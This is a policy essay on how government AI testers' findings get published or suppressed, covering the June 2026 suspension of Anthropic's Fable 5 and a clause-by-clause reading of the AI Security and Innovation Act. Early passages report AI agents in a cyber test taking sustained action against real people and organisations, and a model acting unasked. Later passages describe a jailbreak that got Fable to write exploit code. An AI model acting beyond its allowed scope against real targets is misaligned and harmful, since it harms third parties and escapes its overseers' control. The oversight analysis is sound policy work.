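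A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. OpenAI would have struggled to use the September result to sell GPT-6 Astra, because it concerned the model's willingness to do something nobody had asked it to do. AISI published the result six days after OpenAI had released two other models without giving AISI access, when a body afraid of losing more access might have waited. Publishing it is the best evidence so far that AISI can resist pressure from developers, although it doesn't show how AISI would respond to pressure from ministers.

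However, the result came late for customers, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. AISI had tested the model before the release, but may have needed the time to run further simulations or check its conclusions. A published timetable would let outsiders judge whether a gap like this was due to careful work or delay.

The October publication concerned AISI's own mistake. During a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, described its new security measures on 1 October and then analysed the model's behaviour. It deserves credit for that, but it had an interest in whether readers blamed Anthropic's model or its own test environment. An outside investigator would have been better placed to judge how much each was to blame.

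The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps much of its work private. It has tested more than 30 models but lists only a handful of reports on single named models. It releases some results later in another form. Its July 2026 comparison, which drew on internal tests from 2025, found that two Chinese models performed about as well as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Such comparisons are useful to governments, but a customer choosing a model in 2025 would have wanted the underlying results then.

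Britain's public memoranda with developers don't specify what a company may check or cut before a finding is published. A company should be able to correct factual errors, identify trade secrets and ask for time to fix a flaw, but it shouldn't be able to rewrite the conclusion.

When the US Government Accountability Office audits an agency, it sends the agency a draft, allows up to 30 days for comments, and usually prints the agency's written reply in the report. AISI could do the same with developers, so that readers see both the testers' conclusion and the company's objection instead of a compromise between them. The same rule should apply to the host department, since ministers also have reasons to soften a text.

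### What the AI Office must publish

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish the results of the AI Office's evaluations of those models. Officials must also protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. Because the AI Office has the deepest legal access to models of any reviewer, it also has the most confidential material to protect.

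The Digital Services Act requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, including the company's name and any penalty. The AI Act's articles on model developers contain no similar duty. The Commission will probably announce a large fine anyway, because publicity deters other companies. But an evaluation that ends without a fine could easily stay private, even if it revealed a serious weakness that the developer then fixed.

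Citizens can ask the Commission for documents under the EU's general access rules. If the Commission refuses, it must explain why, and the applicant can challenge the refusal before the EU courts or complain to the European Ombudsman. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A frontier developer could invoke the commercial interests exception for almost any report on its model. The EU could avoid these disputes by requiring the Office to write a public summary of every evaluation from the start.

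### Four ways to stop a finding from disappearing

The strongest remedy is a duty to publish a summary within a set time, and medical research shows its value and its limits. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results, usually within a year. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked more than 4,200 trials that were due to report. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any.

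A similar duty for AI would need a deadline that runs from a date officials can't move. If it ran from the approval of a final report, a minister could keep the report in draft forever. It would be safer to require a summary within, say, 30 days of the model's release, even if testing wasn't finished. The testers could label the summary preliminary, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. It should list every subject they tested, so that nobody could drop a chapter on censorship or deception unnoticed.

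Officials will sometimes have a good reason to withhold a finding, and the second remedy is to make them put that reason in writing. A named official would have to sign it, which would prevent the sort of confusion that surrounded the June halt. Officials could evade this duty by writing "national security" every time, so a statute could require a separate reason for each withheld passage, let an inspector general with a security clearance check it, and end the secrecy after six months unless the official renewed it.

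Reasons are of limited use if nobody can enforce disclosure. In September 2026, after a lawsuit under the US Freedom of Information Act, the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project about documents on its AI testing framework. The national cyber director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A requester can go back to court, but only by accepting another long wait.

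The third remedy, a confidential copy for legislators, doesn't depend on a court. The testers would send their full report to the relevant committees when they finished it, without asking the host's permission. This would also cover unreleased models, which a publication deadline tied to release would miss. Its weakness is that legislators may be unable to discuss what they have read, and a majority from the president's party may not want to. Both parties' senior members should therefore receive the report directly. Officials could still tell the testers not to write anything down, so the law should also require the testers to send the committees a list of every test they start.

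The fourth safeguard is joint publication with a foreign partner. If the White House had tried to suppress the Kimi K3 report, AISI would still have had the results and could have published them in Britain. But a government can evade this safeguard by denying the partner access, as the White House reportedly did with new American models in September 2026. The partner may also choose not to publish. British ministers bargaining for access to American models would hesitate to publish a finding that the White House wanted to keep secret. An agreement should at least let either body publish alone if the other misses a deadline.

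| Remedy | Pressure it resists best | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary within a set time | Quiet delay by the host or the developer | Miss the deadline if nobody imposes a penalty, or publish a vague summary |
| Written reasons for withholding | Informal instructions from politicians or security officials | Repeat a standard phrase about national security |
| Confidential copy to legislators | Attempts by the executive to hide a finding | Give oral briefings only, or rely on legislators' duty of secrecy |
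| Joint publication | Suppression by one government | Deny the partner the model, or persuade it to stay silent |

These remedies work better together. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act has its own publication clauses, and any such law could both set a public deadline and require that legislators automatically receive a copy. A minister who missed the deadline would then know that members of both parties already had the report and could ask about it by name.

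## Turning a finding into a decision

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market. Government testers had tried to break the safeguards of one of them before its launch, but no public document shows what they concluded or whether the officials who issued the order knew their conclusions. Most of the protections for testers would not have helped, because nobody was required to consider the testers' findings.

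### One body or two

A government can have the same body test models and decide what to do about them, or it can separate the two tasks. The European Commission comes close to combining them. A body that does both can't easily overlook its own results, and its testers know what evidence the decision requires. But they also know what action their findings are likely to lead to, which could influence what they write.

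Suppose a test suggests a 15% chance that a model will enable an attack costing $1 billion, and that suspending the model would cost its customers $100 million. The expected damage is $150 million, so suspension is worthwhile. If the testers must order the suspension themselves and expect a fight with the developer's lawyers, they could avoid the fight by reporting 8%, which lowers the expected damage to $80 million, below the cost of suspension. Few outsiders could prove that the testers' honest estimate was 15%.

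If somebody else decides, the testers can just report their estimate of 15%. A minister who thinks suspension would cost $200 million can keep the model on sale without changing that estimate, and voters can judge the minister's reasoning. But testers who lose nothing from a false alarm may raise too many, and the minister may ignore their report or prefer a more convenient one from someone else.

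In the US in June 2026, CAISI tested models and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, could restrict them. Separating these roles brought few of the possible benefits because both bodies answered to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who could restrict a model without consulting CAISI.

### What the documents show

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to approved partners defending computer networks. Three days later, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, he required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign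 employees, could use either model. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has often used such letters to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

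The letter cited a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence, and powers over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used those powers, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick mentioned the risk of military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia deploying the models, but Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics.

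Lawyers disagreed about whether he had the authority. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely, and experts told Reuters that the export rules don't cover remote access. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, summarised the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026): export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses.

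The fullest official explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. His answer doesn't establish that CAISI recommended the order or had tested the weakness that prompted it.

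Anthropic has disclosed more about the testing than the government has. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI and private testers spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The statement does not name CAISI, but Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline.

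After the suspension, CAISI tested both the original safeguards and a new version. Its researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Because CAISI's reports had been halted, the public learned its verdict from Anthropic, the company under review.

### What unnamed sources add

Accounts of how the decision came about rely mostly on anonymous sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces it to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon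 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The next morning Bessent met then White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Officials then held three calls with Amodei. A White House official told Politico that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Politico names seven officials who joined at least some of the calls, none of them from CAISI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but the technical meetings Transformer says he held with Anthropic took place the following Monday, after the order.

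The two sides give conflicting accounts of those hours. A senior White House official said the administration had begged Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic said the administration did not beg, but set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. Accounts from Anthropic's side also differ on what happened before launch. One person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's release, while Axios' source said only that it had not objected.

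Amazon's report may not have been the main reason. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. If that is right, officials were worried about who could use the models, and no test of Fable's safeguards would have settled that.

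### How access returned, and the delay to GPT-5.6

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reported that all eight it tried, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings.

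Anthropic still changed its safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often, so the agreement had a downside for customers.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in a letter that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. CAISI's tests may have given him grounds to lift the controls, but Transformer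 reports that Bessent and Wiles had also pressed the Commerce Department to restore access.

Much less is known about GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited its launch on 26 June, saying that the government had asked it to, and the administration later approved a wider release. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved. There was no public order that a court or Congress could examine. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models for two weeks, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

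### Was CAISI's finding ignored?

CAISI could not have assessed Amazon's technique before the launch, because Amazon's researchers found it afterwards. But officials could have asked CAISI whether the technique gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic claimed to have an answer by that evening, and CAISI could probably have checked the claim over the weekend. No public account shows that anyone asked it to before Lutnick sent the letter.

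CAISI did have its earlier tests. If it told officials that Fable's safeguards were strong, they seem to have given that little weight, as Transformer concludes. This isn't necessarily improper, because safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still be too weak for a model that could help an attacker shut down a bank.

Officials could also properly consider matters outside CAISI's expertise, such as which foreign organisations had access to Mythos. Punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon would have been improper. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, denied any connection between the dispute and the officials' decision.

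The administration gave different reasons at different times. Lutnick's letter was about foreign military intelligence. Two days later, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In July, Kessler cited an evaluation of the risks. These reasons could all be true, but each would require a different response from a developer: cutting off certain customers, cooperating faster or repairing a safeguard. The licence requirement was also poorly suited to the jailbreak, since its terms would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak.

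Most likely, officials had a reassuring finding about the safeguards in general, relied on Amazon and the NSA for the new problem, and turned to CAISI when they needed a way to lift the order. This account depends heavily on unnamed sources, and a single internal memo could disprove it.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask which evaluations he had relied on, who had prepared them and who would decide whether to restore access (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators were still asking in a letter which officials evaluated models and made the decisions, and they also asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

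### A board that can only recommend

American transport law has a way to avoid this uncertainty. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It began in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, partly because its investigators might have to criticise the department's own agencies.

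When the board makes a recommendation to the department, the transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. The secretary can accept all or part of it, or refuse, but must give a timetable for any action and reasons for any refusal. The public can read both the recommendation and the reply. The Supreme Court has weakened board members' job security, and Donald Trump dismissed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025, so it is useful that the secretary's duty to reply doesn't depend on that security.

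The board says that recipients have acted on more than 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body with no power to give orders, but the board itself judges whether a response is acceptable. The figure also includes recommendations to companies and states, which have no duty to reply, and the board could raise it by asking for less.

The figure also doesn't show how long the action took. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic systems that would stop a train when its driver made a mistake. Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

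AI testers would find it harder than the board does to persuade anyone, because the board usually has wreckage, recordings and deaths that nobody disputes, while a tester can only predict what someone might do with a model. The board can also publish nearly all its evidence. A 90-day deadline for replies is also far too long for AI. A reply to a finding delivered on 12 June would have been due on 10 September, after Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1.

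### A duty to respond for AI

A legislature could keep the written reply and shorten the deadline. Whoever restricted a frontier model would have to state which findings they had relied on or set aside, and why. The table compares such a statement with what the administration and its officials disclosed about June 2026.

| What the decision-maker would have to state | What is known about June 2026 |
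|---|---|
| Findings relied on | Kessler cited "our evaluation"; an unnamed official cited Amazon's report and the NSA |
| Findings set aside, and why | No public explanation |
| Reasons other than test results | Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence; an unnamed official cited Anthropic's conduct |
| Who decided | Lutnick signed the letter; unnamed sources describe a larger group around the president |
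| What would end the restriction | Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but published no standard for the safeguards |

The duty should cover every relevant finding from, say, the previous 60 days, or a minister could escape it by not asking for the testers' report. It should also apply when testers report that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the minister does nothing. It should cover informal requests too. Otherwise governments would handle every case the way the White House handled GPT-5.6, by asking the developer to hold back, which leaves no order to explain.

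A minister could still comply with a sentence such as "we considered all the available evidence". The testers should therefore receive the statement and have the right to publish a correction if it misrepresents their work. With that right, CAISI could have said in June whether it had carried out the evaluation Kessler described.

Security officials would object that they don't have time to write out their reasons in an emergency, and that attackers might learn from those reasons how to break a safeguard. They are right that an order sometimes has to come before the explanation. If a jailbreak really let anyone attack a hospital, people could die while officials spent a day drafting.

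But the order could take effect immediately, with a short statement due in three days and a full one in 14. When the aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it explained in the emergency order itself that satellite data and wreckage evidence suggested the two crashes might have the same cause. Officials who needed to keep a jailbreak secret could describe it in a classified annex for the testers and the congressional intelligence committees. They could still state publicly whether CAISI had tested it and whether they had followed CAISI's advice.

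If the full statement was late, the restriction would lapse. That would give officials a strong reason to meet the deadline, but it could also put a dangerous model back on sale because of late paperwork, so a court should be able to extend the restriction briefly. If the minister had chosen to do nothing, there would be no restriction to lapse, so the testers could instead publish a summary of their finding on the fifteenth day, with a note that the minister had not replied.

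## A worked example: reading a bill for weak points

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a legal basis, is short enough to read clause by clause. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, cares most about continuity. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he called it "unhealthy" for every new administration to start a new agency. A bill written to keep the centre running may still not protect its findings.

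### The latest text

Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action by 18 November.

The House Science Committee had first replaced the bill's original wording with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June. According to the committee, members then adopted three smaller amendments on standards for AI agents, research into explaining models' behaviour, and AI that does AI research by itself. The sponsors of four other amendments withdrew them.

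The text could still change. Obernolte told Saxena in September that the House might combine several AI bills for a vote in December. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported on 24 November that he hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The article gave the centre's budget as $100 million a year, which matches the Great American AI Act draft, not H.R. 9363. If Congress doesn't finish in time, the bill lapses and someone must introduce it again. A Senate bill would also write CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

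### Clause by clause

The table sets each clause against the five stages of a finding: access, testing, writing, release and use.

| Clause | Stage | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A centre inside NIST, with an optional study of moving it | All five | The centre's existence and name, against a president's order | The commerce secretary can still give it instructions |
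| A director whom the secretary appoints through the under secretary | Writing, release | The director must have suitable experience | The secretary can dismiss the director over a finding |
| Voluntary agreements | Access | Nothing against developers | A developer can refuse or leave |
| Publication at the director's choice | Release | The director may publish without a vote or a minister's signature | Politicians and developers can press the director to stay silent |
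| Developer's consent before the centre publishes information it supplied | Release | The developer's secrets | A developer can block part of a report, perhaps most of it |
| Ban on using that information to regulate the developer | Use | Developers' willingness to be frank | Regulators may be unable to act on a finding |
| Direct line to the National Security Council | Release, use | Findings, against a commerce secretary who would bury them | The White House controls the other end |
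| At most 15 specially paid experts | Testing | Some staff, against developers' salary offers | The centre may be too small to check developers' claims |
| $20 million a year | Testing | Nothing, until Congress votes the money | Politicians can starve the centre |
| Expiry after five years | All five | The centre's legal basis until then | Developers and politicians can oppose renewal |

A statute would be a real gain for CAISI. Transformer describes the bill as calling for a study of moving the centre out of NIST, but the bill says only that the secretary "may" carry it out. The study would consider only places inside the Commerce Department, so it couldn't recommend an independent commission without exceeding its terms.

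The bill would keep the present arrangement on access. A rival bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require developers to give the NSA their models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before launch.

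H.R. 9363 also gives politicians some influence over what the centre tests. The director must define which AI systems the main duties cover "in coordination with" the White House science adviser, the director of national intelligence and the head of CISA. The 16 June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) left the definition to NIST and the centre. An official could treat "coordination" as a right to block a definition the administration considered too broad.

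The list of subjects covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), from Representative George Whitesides, added autonomous AI research "as considered practicable and appropriate". Representative Valerie Foushee withdrew another *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which would have named model misalignment and sabotage. The director could still study both subjects, because the bill allows evaluations of "any relevant" AI system. But a secretary who disliked them could point out that Congress had left them off the list.

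For the writing stage, the substitute added a requirement that the centre's publications go through NIST's internal review. That gives scientists an established procedure to cite when someone wants to soften a conclusion. But the requirement applies only as far as the director finds "practicable and appropriate", and the review has no deadline, so a director under pressure could skip it or use it to delay publication.

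The limit of 15 experts seems to contain a drafting mistake. The bill lets the secretary pay technical specialists up to the vice president's salary, and limits appointments "under this subsection" to 15. But the same subsection also lets the secretary hire the centre's ordinary staff, so read literally, the limit could cover all of them too. Congress surely didn't mean that, and changing "subsection" to "paragraph" would fix it.

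The $20 million is twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, but less than the $27 million NIST requested for 2027. Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift the limit on experts, then withdrew both. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that caps new spending in a bill. Babin, the committee's chairman, thought the centre might need even more than the amendments proposed (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

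If the bill became law in December 2026, it would expire in December 2031, during the next president's term. Congress can extend an expiring law temporarily instead of renewing it for a full term. It gave a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats ten years, and since September 2025 has relied on temporary extensions, the latest of which ends on 11 December 2026.

### A developer objects

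Suppose a developer gives the centre an unreleased model and a confidential description of the filter that screens users' requests. The testers get past the filter in 40 of 100 attempts and draft a report. The developer complains that the number will mislead its customers.

The company would look first at its agreement with the centre. The bill doesn't limit what these agreements may contain or require anyone to publish them, so the company might have negotiated a right to edit drafts, or even a veto.

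If the developer hadn't, it could refuse consent. The centre would then have to remove the description of the filter, but the bill doesn't make clear whether it would also have to remove the result. On a narrow reading, the developer supplied the model but the testers produced the score, so they can publish it. On a broad reading, the model is information from the developer, and any score reveals something about it. The narrow reading is more natural, because the broad one would leave the director with almost nothing to publish about unreleased models. But since 1979 the Supreme Court has allowed companies to sue agencies over the release of their information, and the threat of a lawsuit might keep the report in draft until after the launch.

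The developer could also appeal to the commerce secretary, who could tell the director that publication wasn't "appropriate". Or it could threaten to withhold its next model. It can therefore block the technical details on its own, but to block the score it needs the director, the secretary or a judge to take its side. The developer would have less leverage if the model were already on sale, because the centre could test it as a customer without an agreement.

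The director could send the result to the National Security Council in confidence, whatever happened to the public report. However, on the broad reading of the ban on regulation, the commerce secretary could not use tests by the government's own centre as grounds to restrict a model, but could use a tip from another company, as officials reportedly did in June 2026.

### The White House asks for silence

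Now suppose the developer has no objection. The testers have found that a leading American model has weaker safeguards than a Chinese competitor, and a White House official wants nothing published before a trade summit.

1. The official telephones the director. Since the director "may" publish, the director may also decide not to, without giving a reason or keeping a record. The case probably ends here.
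2. If the director refuses, the official calls the commerce secretary, who can order the director to hold the report or appoint someone more cooperative. The bill provides no fixed term and no protection against dismissal.
3. Meanwhile the report can wait. NIST's review has no time limit, and the director must consult the science adviser, three cabinet departments and the intelligence agencies about the centre's evaluations. None of them has a formal veto, but any of them could ask for another week.
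4. Officials could classify the result. The bill allows "classified or unclassified evaluations, as appropriate", and doesn't specify who chooses. Presidential rules forbid classifying information merely to avoid embarrassment, though few people would be in a position to check.
5. The director looks for another way out. The direct line to the National Security Council leads back to the White House. The bill lets the director share information with a foreign partner such as AISI, which could publish in Britain, but the secretary could forbid that too.

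Congress might never hear of the report. The secretary must send two committees an annual account of the centre's budget, goals and consultations, but it doesn't have to list the centre's evaluations. A committee that learned of the finding could demand the report. The consent clause restricts making information public, so it shouldn't prevent the committee from receiving a confidential copy.

The director, the secretary, or the White House acting through either of them could therefore stop a report's release without putting anything in writing. The 2026 halt on CAISI's reports would have been just as easy under this bill.

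### Three amendments

These amendments focus on findings that the centre has already reached. They don't force developers to hand over models. That would require enforcement powers, which the bill expressly denies the director, and members who voted for a voluntary scheme might withdraw their support.

The first would replace the clause on optional publication:

> The Director shall publish a summary of each evaluation within 30 days of the model's release or, if the model is already on sale, within 60 days of the first test. The summary shall name the model and version, list every subject tested and give the main results. The Director may omit details that would help an attacker, but shall mark each omission.

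A director who received the call from the White House could then answer that the law left no choice, and the secretary couldn't lawfully order otherwise. The paperwork would be modest. CAISI completed about 16 evaluations a year up to May 2026, so if each summary took a scientist two weeks, the total would be 32 weeks of work a year. The bigger drawbacks are that some summaries would be hasty, and that developers who feared publicity might offer fewer models or offer them later.

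The second would narrow the clauses on consent and regulation:

> The Center needs a developer's consent only to publish documents and technical details that the developer supplied in confidence. Test results and conclusions belong to the Center. The developer has ten working days to comment on a draft, and the Center shall print the comments. Governments may use the results to restrict a dangerous model, but not to fine the developer that supplied it.

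In the first case, the developer could still keep the design of its filter confidential, but not the 40% figure. It could also explain to customers in the same report why it thought the figure was misleading. The ten days would have to fall within the publication deadline. Otherwise, the developer could use them to delay the report.

This change could make developers less open. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations told Congress that fast sharing of cyber threats depends on legal certainty. The associations have an interest in legal protection, but their point is plausible, and a company is likely to be more guarded about faults in its own product than about an outside hacker. The ban on fines is meant to limit this effect. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House bill for a board to investigate cyber and AI incidents,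 goes further. It would rule out civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Even under the narrower ban on fines, a developer that had concealed a serious fault might escape punishment if the centre's test was the only evidence.

The third would make silence harder to arrange by telephone:

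> When an evaluation ends, the Director shall send the full report to the senior Republican and senior Democrat on each of the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Anyone outside the Center who asks it to delay, change or withhold a finding shall do so in writing, and the Director shall forward the request to those four members within seven days. The Secretary shall give the four members reasons 30 days before dismissing a Director.

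Classified passages would go to the intelligence committees. The amendment doesn't depend on protecting the director from dismissal, a protection the Supreme Court has made legally doubtful. A White House official could still telephone the director, but a director who didn't want to take the blame could ask for the message in writing. Congress would have to accept a greater risk of leaks, and developers would know that more people were reading about their weaknesses. A president might also claim that his officials' messages were privileged, and the model could be off the market before a court settled the claim.

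If the sponsors could win only one of these, they should choose the duty to publish. The new consent clause would achieve little if the director could still publish nothing, and legislators who received a confidential report might be unable to discuss it. A duty to publish also adds no spending to the bill, so the House rule that kept the centre's budget at $20 million would not block it.
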